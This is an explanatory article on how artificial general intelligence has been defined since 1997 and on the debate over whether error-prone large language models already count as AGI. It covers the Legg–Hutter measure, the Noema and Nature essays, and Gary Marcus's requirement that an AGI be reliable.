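# Reliability in the definition of AGI, and the dispute over whether AGI has been reached

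## How AGI was first defined, and what the definitions say about correctness

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks instead of one. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be, and how well and how consistently a system must perform across it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement to conflicting values. Since 2023, a number of researchers and executives have claimed that AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be close, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Some critics answer that a system which often gets easy questions wrong cannot qualify, and that the definition should require consistent correctness. One name for a system that meets that requirement is "artificial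 generally correct intelligence".

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to predict the next word in a text, and this training enables it to answer questions, write code and use software tools. Developers call an LLM an agent when they run it in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal. They compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date.

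### Generality, capability and reliability

Arguments about AGI tend to conflate generality, capability and reliability. A restaurant cook can illustrate the difference. Generality is the range of dishes the cook can make with some competence. Capability is what the cook can do at least some of the time, such as make a soufflé as fine as any in the city. Reliability is how consistently the cook does what they are capable of, over repeated attempts and in changed conditions. It suffers if three in ten of the soufflés collapse, and more in a different oven. A stand that sells only omelettes and never spoils one is far more reliable than this cook, but hardly general at all.

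A single benchmark score can hide whether a system has gaps in its range or is unreliable. A system that scores 70% may solve the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, or it may solve each of the 100 on seven tries out of ten. Somebody deciding whether to use the system would want to know which.

A system's breadth is also separate from how good it is at its best. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

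### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production would make any confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. "Usable" implies some dependability, since an army can't use a system it can't rely on, but the definition doesn't include a numerical standard for reliability.

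The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper at the time. According to Goertzel (2011), *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already had another meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built a machine like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Goertzel has also credited Peter Voss, another AGI researcher, with part of the reasoning, which was that psychologists already spoke of general intelligence, the "g factor" that IQ tests are supposed to measure, so adding "artificial" would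 name the machine version. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel a few years later.

Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) has a 2007 copyright, though Goertzel has elsewhere dated it to 2005 and 2006. Most of the text dates from 2002 and 2003.

The group chose the word "general" to emphasise breadth, which helps explain why they left out correctness. In the 1990s, when funding and confidence in the field were low, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines passed for "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser. Respectable researchers worked on narrow AI, meaning programs for one specialised job such as chess or medical diagnosis. Some of those programs did their one job very well, so the field could already achieve correctness within a domain, at least sometimes, but it lacked breadth.

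### What the early definitions require

The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the goal as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself, with its own "strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". So weaknesses are in the description from the start. The chapter then lists what such a system should have, if it is to emulate human general intelligence roughly:

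- the ability to solve general problems without restriction to a domain, "in the same sense that a human can";
- most probably, particular efficiency in particular domains and contexts;
- the ability to use its general and specialised abilities together;
- the ability to learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- the ability to get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them.

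No item in the list concerns an error rate. The first item makes a comparison with humans, but Pennachin and Goertzel go on to say that human intelligence is "not all that general". They note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much more accurately when the same problem comes up in a familiar social setting. A human standard would therefore allow accuracy that varies with the wording of the question. The last item could support a stricter reading, because a system that repeats the same mistake however often it meets the problem is not getting better with experience.

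Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, came closer to a standard of correctness in a 2005 article titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". A machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

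Nilsson's word "acceptably" sets a minimum standard for each job, and the machine's score is the share of jobs in which it meets that standard. A machine that is superb at four jobs in ten and hopeless at the rest scores 40%. One that gets nine-tenths of every job right could in principle score zero, if the remaining tenth is bad enough that no employer would tolerate it. Nilsson does not say what the standard is, and it presumably varies with the work. A receptionist who mishears one caller in fifty keeps the job, but a financial examiner who makes up one figure in fifty probably does not.

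Later in the article, Nilsson loosened the test to ask only whether machines could automate a job, not whether anyone had automated it. He did so partly because many present jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made the idea easier to test by suggesting a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Exams make the test practical, but they lose most of what Nilsson's version would reveal about consistency, because an examiner sees the work once, while an employer sees it every day for years.

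MIRI listed three other tests alongside it, and they differ in how much consistency they would demand. To win the largest Loebner Prize, in a contest based on the Turing test, a program would probably have to fool half the judges over a 30-minute conversation. That is an explicit success rate, but for passing as human, which has little to do with being correct. Goertzel's "robot college student" has to enrol at a university and earn a degree, which requires passing marks over several years. In the "coffee test", a robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. The version MIRI quotes describes one house, while Foresight Institute's version requires making coffee in "any randomly-chosen home". This small change of wording implicitly adds a reliability requirement, because success in any home is much harder to guarantee.

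MIRI also described a hypothetical "Kludge AI", stitched together from the best narrow programs, that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. This looks like an early description of what people now call jagged performance. MIRI did not count the Kludge AI as an AGI because it could not necessarily carry what it learned in one domain to another or take on fairly arbitrary new problems. Its unevenness did not rule it out, since MIRI observed that individual humans are also terrible or mediocre at most things.

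### The Legg–Hutter measure

The most exact of the early texts is mathematical. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula. The wording quoted here is from the fuller treatment, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), but a version of the sentence was already in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005).

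In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and the total reward in any environment is capped at 1. Almost any game or test can be described this way. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is wrong about half the time. An agent can therefore be optimal and still often be wrong when it lacks the information to do better.

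The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action;
- μ is one environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, within the limit on total reward;
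- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit.

The environments are weighted because infinitely many of them cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

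They call the result a weighted sum. The weights have a finite total, so dividing by that total gives a weighted average without changing how agents rank. Like any average, it rises when the agent does better in any environment, and it sets no minimum that the agent must reach in every environment. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits, and so a weight of 1/8, and another has 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. If an agent goes from full reward to none in the second, its weighted sum falls by 1/32. Improving from 0.50 to 0.75 in the first makes up the whole loss.

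V is itself an average, the expected reward over all the ways the interaction might go, and this second average matters just as much for reliability. An agent that earns the full reward on half its runs and nothing on the other half has a V of 0.5, the same as an agent that earns 0.5 every time. More frequent success raises the score, but the score does not depend on how evenly success is spread over attempts or environments.

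In one of Legg and Hutter's own examples, a very basic learner ranks above Deep Blue, which can only play chess. The learner keeps a table of how well each action has worked before. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random the other 10%, which sometimes turns up a better strategy. Legg and Hutter consider this ranking right for a measure of *general* intelligence, even though Deep Blue is nearly flawless at chess and the learner regularly acts at random.

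Legg and Hutter also use an example of bad luck to argue that an intelligent agent need not succeed in every situation. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player wins the note by saying "Yes". By the 13th note any sensible player says "Yes", and the questioner, who has planned this from the start, shoots them. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter conclude that what counts is choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. This excuses errors caused by bad luck, but not a model's false statement when it had the evidence to answer correctly.

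The formula also gives some support to critics of unreliable systems. Simple environments carry the most weight, so failing in them lowers the score most, and Legg and Hutter say that a very high score implies good performance in most simple environments. This is only roughly a penalty for getting easy questions wrong, because an environment is "simple" in their sense if a short program can describe it, and they distinguish this from "easy". A question that any child can answer may depend on a lot of messy knowledge about the world, which no short program contains.

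Neither side should rely too heavily on the formula. It defines machine intelligence on a continuous scale and sets no score at which a system becomes an AGI. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem of building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights also depend on which idealised computer is used to measure program length. Some readers reject the weighting outright. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, welcomes the wide range of environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights would change which failures lower the score most, but as long as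 the total is a sum, success in one environment can still offset failure in another.

Besides the ordinary average, *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a measure with a floor, which is the highest score that a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. Whoever sets the standard picks that share. Suppose two systems are tested on ten equally common tasks. The first scores 0.9 on eight of them and 0.1 on the other two, for an average of 0.74. The second scores 0.7 on all ten. The first system has the higher average, but if the standard allows failure on at most one task in ten, its score drops to 0.1 and the second's stays at 0.7. Which system is closer to AGI therefore depends on the choice of measure, and Legg and Hutter chose the average.

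### What the early texts leave open

None of these texts states how often an AGI may be wrong, or that there is no limit. People who hold that AGI has arrived can cite the emphasis on breadth, the weaknesses that Pennachin and Goertzel expected, and a formula in which failures can be offset. People who want a reliability requirement can cite Nilsson's "acceptably" and the heavy weight on simple environments. The second group has the harder case to make from the texts alone, because apart from Nilsson's unspecified minimum, they would be adding a requirement, as the psychologist Gary Marcus later did in a definition that explicitly includes reliability. But the lack of such a requirement is weak evidence that the early writers considered and rejected one, because they had no system that was broad enough, and wrong often enough, to make them address the question.

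Anyone who defines AGI now has to settle at least five things.

Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count. Nilsson's list of jobs includes cleaning, which takes a body. Other definitions leave out physical work, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat as a judgement about which work has value. How often each kind of task comes up also matters. Majumdar proves that a very small shift towards tasks on which a system fails badly can be enough to disqualify it as AGI.

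Most definitions compare the machine with people, but Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ enormously in training, culture and access to tools. Legg and Hutter's scale does not rely on this comparison. They could not say where a human would rank on it, but suspected that it might not be very high.

Nilsson required a system's work to be acceptable. OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers a similar range of work but sets a higher standard, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

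Definitions of AGI can differ in how consistently they require a system to perform. A definition can average results over tasks and attempts, set a minimum for each task, or allow a stated share of failures. It can also require that results hold up when someone rewords the question or changes the setting. A system may meet one of these requirements and miss the others.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether to limit the resources a system may use. Goertzel's definition of general intelligence, as MIRI quotes it, includes achieving complex goals "using limited computational resources". Legg and Hutter thought such a limit was unnecessary or wrong. They argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Majumdar wants every claim of AGI to state how much computing power, memory, practice, time and use of outside tools the system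 is allowed. Reliability depends especially on such conditions. The harness, which is the software around a model during a test, may let it search the web, run its own code and try again after an error, and a person may be checking the output. If a system is right 99% of the time under those conditions and 80% of the time alone, anyone who calls it an AGI has to say which figure the claim is based on.

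## The view that AGI has arrived, mistakes included

Some researchers think that AGI arrived years ago and that its mistakes are no reason to deny it. They take the word "general" literally, so they count a system as AGI if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody trained it for. In their view, its errors affect only how good an AGI it is.

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues made a cautious version of the claim that AGI has arrived, in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Others have since made the claim without that caution, including the economist Tyler Cowen when OpenAI released o3 in 2025. The fullest arguments for it are in two essays, one in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 and the other in the journal *Nature*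 in 2026.

### The *Noema* essay

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the LLMs of 2023 had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas is the Google vice president whom Musser later interviewed, and Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. They admitted at the outset that the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals invented scholarly citations and court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple arithmetic wrong.

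Their case starts with what earlier AI could do. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and could do nothing else. SYSTRAN translated, and Deep Blue played chess. In their view, training one model on several tasks did not make it general, because it still worked only on tasks its engineers had anticipated. An LLM can attempt a task described only in the user's message. Their example is "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, which a model can try to produce after reading the definition. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it matters most to the argument because it extends a model's range from what was in the training text to whatever somebody can describe.

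Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count the ability to follow new instructions as one of five kinds of breadth. The other four are topics (anything people have written about online), tasks (from summarising to customer service), modalities (text and images, and in some systems sound, video or robot sensors) and languages. The models could translate even between pairs of languages that had no example translations in the training data. From this breadth, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that the models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and has a measurable result. Those conditions exclude physical work and anything whose quality is hard to measure. They don't define "competently", the term a critic of unreliable systems would most want defined.

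Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use a comparison with early computers to argue that defects don't matter. Programmers could give the ENIAC, completed in 1945, instructions that ran in sequence, repeated in loops or depended on conditions. Predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer lacked this flexibility, which is why people now regard the ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list reliability among the ways later machines far exceeded it, along with speed, memory and ease of use, and they expect the history of AGI to follow the same course.

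The comparison is right that people name a kind of machine after its first clumsy example. But a computer is general-purpose because of the instructions it accepts, and an engineer can confirm that from the design even when half the valves have blown. Nobody can confirm an LLM's generality from its design. The evidence is that the model does many different tasks well enough, which again raises the question of how well it must do them. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, by joiningdots, also points out that "general" has two meanings here. Electricity is a general-purpose technology because it has many applications, whereas people usually judge general intelligence by comparison with human cognition.

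Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argue that fixing every flaw, including those that people have, would amount to building an artificial superintelligence, which they call "a whole other project". This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a machine that never errs, but it has less force against someone who only wants a machine that doesn't invent court cases, since most lawyers can avoid that with ordinary human intelligence.

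A critic could also use other parts of the essay. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that the models of 2023 were not fit to be lawyers or doctors, even though they could pass law and medical exams. A person who passes such an exam can usually do a great deal that was not on it, while a model's training may have fitted it closely to the type of question asked. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish prescriptive from empirical criticism. A prescriptive critic says that an AGI must be built in a certain way, for instance with explicit logical symbols, whatever its results. An empirical critic predicts that a given method will not work. They reject prescriptive criticism because they think passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should amend the test. A reliability requirement would amend the test without specifying how to build the machine, so by their own rule it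 is legitimate to propose one.

They do give one reason to be careful with strict scoring, citing work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on problems with five-digit numbers. If only a completely correct answer scores, small models get nothing and larger ones seem to acquire arithmetic suddenly. If the test includes shorter numbers and gives partial credit for correct digits, the improvement is gradual. A definition of AGI that counted only fully correct work could likewise make AGI seem to arrive suddenly, in large part because of how the work was marked. Still, users often need the whole answer to be correct, as with the total on an invoice.

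### Generality and level as separate dimensions

Agüera y Arcas repeated the claim in September 2026, after the release of Astra, and attributed the disagreement to a change in what people mean by "AGI". He told Musser that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. In Musser's paraphrase, the level of intelligence is independent of generality, which his contrast between pocket calculators and early LLMs illustrates.

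In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd classifies a chess program that plays badly as narrow and weak, Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and perhaps GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as general and weak. A system can also be general and strong. Reliability seems to belong with strength in this scheme. If so, someone who says an LLM is too error-prone to be an AGI is making the same sort of mistake as someone who says a slow car isn't a car.

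This is probably the best argument for the view, but the two dimensions are not fully independent. Range is the number of tasks a system can do, and counting them requires deciding how often the system has to succeed. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and a system succeeds at least 95% of the time on 60 of them, between 50% and 95% of the time on 30, and less than half the time on 10. Its range is 60 tasks if the standard is 95% and 90 tasks if the standard is 50%. Measuring generality therefore already requires a standard of reliability, and the dispute is over where to set it. Todd treats both scales as continuous and any cut-off as arbitrary, but still thinks the human level is a natural place to draw the line, which brings level back into the definition.

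Agüera y Arcas argues that the models became general by learning to predict the next word, a narrow task that takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world to do well. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that this is not true of people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning do not separate cleanly in LLMs. Today's models can also use other software where they are weak, such as a calculator for long multiplication.

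The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, reasons similarly. He argues that engineers trained every landmark system from the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network, to the protein-folding program AlphaFold for a particular purpose. They trained language models for a purpose too, but the models gained abilities far beyond it, so Sloan concludes that "generality has been achieved". *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, gives four criteria that its author would have named in 2018: novel reasoning, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". Because the last criterion only requires attempting tasks, a system could meet it and still fail at most of what it tried. The post calls the result "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label. One commenter replied that competence drops steeply outside programming.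 Another held that AGI can't have exceptions, so a system would be narrow if it couldn't do even one computer task that a typical person can. That standard seems too strict, because by the same logic a person who can't do one thing that most people can would lack general intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas does not always use the term "AGI" in the way he recommended to Musser. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), published a week after Musser's article, states in its summary that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents that can jointly do more than any one model, which implies that it has not arrived yet. The essay may be using the term for something larger, but if the wording is a slip, it shows how hard it is to use "AGI" to mean breadth alone.

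### The *Nature* essay

Philosopher of science Eddy Keming Chen, machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, linguist Leon Bergen and AI ethics and policy specialist David Danks published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refine it into two conditions, breadth and depth. As Johnson explains in an article for their university, breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in those domains. They don't set an exact threshold. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that any threshold would be arbitrary and that clear cases are enough. For example, people clearly have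 general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't.

Chen and colleagues say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because few people know everything even in their own speciality. They say it doesn't require universal mastery either, because no individual can do every cognitive task. In their view, it also doesn't have to resemble the human mind or surpass it. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and added, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

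They judge machines as people judge one another, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the head. No single test decides the matter, and the evidence comes in three grades:

- Turing-test level, which takes basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- expert level, which takes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
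- superhuman level, which takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026 they held that the leading LLMs had reached the first two grades. They did not think general intelligence required the superhuman grade, since few people ever reach it. Another group at their university had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

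Most of this evidence records peak performance, so it is weak evidence of reliability. A gold medal shows that a system can solve very hard problems in one sitting, but it shows little about how often the same system slips on easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that excel at complex tasks and still make basic errors of fact and logic. Accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when irrelevant information is added to the question, and models often miscount the objects in a picture. Chen and colleagues ask for "strong performance" within each domain, but the phrase does not specify whether a system's best, average or worst work has to be strong, and these may differ widely.

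Chen and colleagues write that hallucination is becoming less common and "does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", since people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them confidently. They attribute the stricter demand to industry leaders, who, they say, set standards by profitability and so ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which is more than anyone asks of an individual person. They regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it.

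They concede that present LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted as people do, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user triggers a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would count as intelligent. Autonomy is relevant to moral responsibility, they say, and people assume that intelligence needs it because the two go together in humans. The Oracle is an awkward example to use in defence of error-prone systems, because it persuades partly through the accuracy of its answers. An oracle that regularly invented its answers would be less obviously intelligent.

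They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, they say, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. They answer the objection that LLMs have no model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Nor do they count it against LLMs that a child learns from far fewer examples, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.

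### The shared argument

Neither essay sets its reasoning out in steps, but both support something like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do a wide range of cognitive tasks competently, including tasks nobody trained it for.
2. Performance decides whether a system meets that standard. Its inner workings, its material, and whether it has a body, consciousness or goals of its own do not.
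3. Nobody should ask more of a machine than of an individual person, and people have general intelligence.
4. Mistakes do not disqualify a system with a wide enough range, even if they are frequent and some are on easy questions.
5. Current LLMs have a wide enough range and are competent across it.
6. Therefore current LLMs are AGI.

Someone who thinks AGI must be reliable rejects premise 4, the one about mistakes. They can accept the earlier premises, including the rule that machines and people should be held to the same standard, and still think that competence at a task includes getting it right consistently. Premise 5 then becomes doubtful, because the evidence for it mostly shows what the systems can do at their best.

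The two essays defend premise 4 in different ways. Agüera y Arcas, at least as Musser reports him, holds that errors affect a system's level of performance, not its generality, so a broad system with a very high error rate would still be an AGI, though a poor one. Chen and colleagues instead compare LLMs with people. Their defence would weaken if LLMs were much less reliable than people at things people find easy, since premise 3 would then count against them. This makes their position easier to undermine with measurements, but also more informative, because it gives some idea of how bad a system would have to be to fall short of AGI.

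### Objections to judging by performance

Most of the philosophers who objected to the *Nature* essay were not mainly concerned with mistakes. Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, used an old thought experiment to argue against its definition. A large enough look-up table, which stores a suitable reply to every possible input, could handle any task done through a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin added that when we infer intelligence in other people from their behaviour, we also know that they are human and use human brains, and that ignoring a machine's origins in the work of a large team of engineers throws away relevant evidence. In reply to another commenter, Maudlin said that results alone could never settle the matter, however good they were.

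Chen and colleagues say that intelligence is a functional property that different materials can realise. This answers the point about brains but not the one about the table, since the table's behaviour is impeccable. A better reply would be that no such table exists or could exist, and that LLMs do well on inputs nobody stored for them. Maudlin expects this reply and says that the table's size is irrelevant because the example is conceptual. The example also bears on the dispute about reliability, because the table never makes a mistake. If Maudlin is right, perfect correctness would not be enough for intelligence either.

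The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition has three faults. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. It is too broad because it doesn't distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal wouldn't exclude pyrite. It also mistakes the effects of intelligence for its essence. Skill in mathematics or language, Feser says, follows from intelligence much as being clear and liquid at room temperature follows from what water is. He holds that intelligence itself consists of forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

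Feser's larger objection is that computers are built only to simulate intelligence. He borrows from the philosopher John Searle to argue that algorithms respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. We know that stage magicians use ordinary methods, so we can conclude that their tricks aren't real magic without weighing evidence. Feser thinks we can conclude just as simply from AI's methods that it isn't really intelligent. In his view, errors can reveal that a program doesn't understand its own words, but removing them yields only "a more convincing simulation".

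The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, since Chen and colleagues name the domains they mean and could drop the word "cognitive". On mimicry, they hold that intelligence is a matter of function, and Feser replies that they assume this without arguing for it. But Feser's magic analogy has a similar gap. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic because we know how it works and what magic would have to be, whereas Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged. Feser would say that the details can't matter, but that is the point in dispute. A commenter on Feser's blog asked whether there is any specific behaviour that a computer could never produce because it lacks real intelligence. If there is none, Feser's objection is about what to call the machines and has no bearing on what they can do.

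Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also rejects the reliance on behaviour, but for a more practical reason. Salvaggio argues that engineers have designed systems to show what philosophers treat as signs of thought, so judging the systems by those signs is circular. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Both objections are somewhat weaker when the test is unfamiliar to the system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's results on one such test, ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to explore strange environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

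### Objections to the idea of general intelligence

Another group of critics doubts that "general intelligence" names one thing. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that not even humans have it, as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, considers this dismissal the important step in their argument. Alan Turing proved that a universal computer can do whatever any other computer can. Easwaran suspects that people have combined this idea with whatever sort of intelligence humans have, and that no being is general in the way the combination implies. Easwaran thinks Legg and Hutter's measure does not help, because it ranks agents only relative to one chosen weighting of problems. People are plainly more general than thermostats, but some animals, corporations and neural networks have ranges of abilities so different from ours that neither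 they nor we are "more general".

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply, makes the related complaint that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the *Nature* title is yes in one sense and no in another. The reply also objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence and that brings to mind science-fiction robots. This is a good reason to define AGI before claiming that it exists, but it doesn't show that the claim is false under the definition they gave.

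Their treatment of bodies and goals drew the sharpest comments. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that they define AGI by what humans can do and then call it "anthropocentric bias" to count movement among those things. He wrote that the radio alien may be intelligent and still not have AGI as they define it. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and he found the Oracle example far too quick as a reply. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) refined Conner's point, arguing that nobody has specified the task in a truly novel situation, so a general intelligence has to work out for itself what is worth doing. On this view the Oracle, with a god behind it, could have done so but chose to wait for questions.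 Another commenter answered that researchers have already built agents that set their own goals, and that companies keep such behaviour out of their products because they want them to be predictable. If so, the lack of autonomy is partly a commercial decision and is weak evidence of what the technology could do.

Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI" or worked on the idea early, are also unpersuaded. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn much better, whereas current models have to take in the entire internet. Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself, and lacks a creative spark. Neither complaint is about errors. Bach's is about how efficiently a system learns, an objection the example of the chess master was supposed to answer. The philosopher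 Elisa Freschi did not think it did, because an LLM reads so much more than an infant hears that Freschi takes the two to learn in different ways.

### Objections to the reply on hallucination

Freschi was also one of the few to challenge the *Nature* essay's answer on mistakes, arguing that it conflates two senses of "hallucinate". A person with a false memory has misremembered something, while a model has picked the wrong statistical association, and its mistakes can be of a completely different kind from ours. Another commenter on Daily Nous proposed a way to test the difference. A philosophy professor who is asked a series of specific questions can say roughly where their knowledge is thin, and those warnings would probably match the professor's actual errors. The commenter claimed that an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable". That is too strong as a general statement, but the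 essay does overlook a difference in how well confidence predicts accuracy. People sometimes make mistakes confidently, but this does not show that their confidence is as poor a guide as a model's.

David Duffy defended the essay in the same thread by comparing LLMs to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, which can lead patients to fill the gaps with invented memories. Duffy argued that someone with such a deficit can still be generally intelligent. This is a better comparison than ordinary forgetfulness, because the errors are severe and the patient often doesn't notice them. It supports premise 4 if the question is whether the system has a mind at all. But few people would let such a patient keep the accounts unsupervised, and Gary Marcus and others who include reliability in the definition think "AGI" ought to mean, in part, a system that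 can be trusted with the work.

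## The view that an AGI must be reliably correct

Gary Marcus and others think that a system which often gets easy things wrong is not an AGI, however many subjects it covers. They accept that LLMs are broad, but they think a machine whose work people have to keep checking doesn't have general intelligence yet.

### Marcus's definition

Marcus included reliability in a definition of AGI six months before ChatGPT came out. After Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus (2022) offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. The bet required a definition, so he wrote that an AGI must be flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

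Earlier definitions of AGI already included flexibility and generality. Marcus didn't explain in the letter what he meant by resourcefulness, but in a 2025 post he cited LLMs' failure to do basic fact-checking as evidence that they lack it. He required reliability "comparable" to that of people, but didn't say which people, on which tasks, or how close it has to be.

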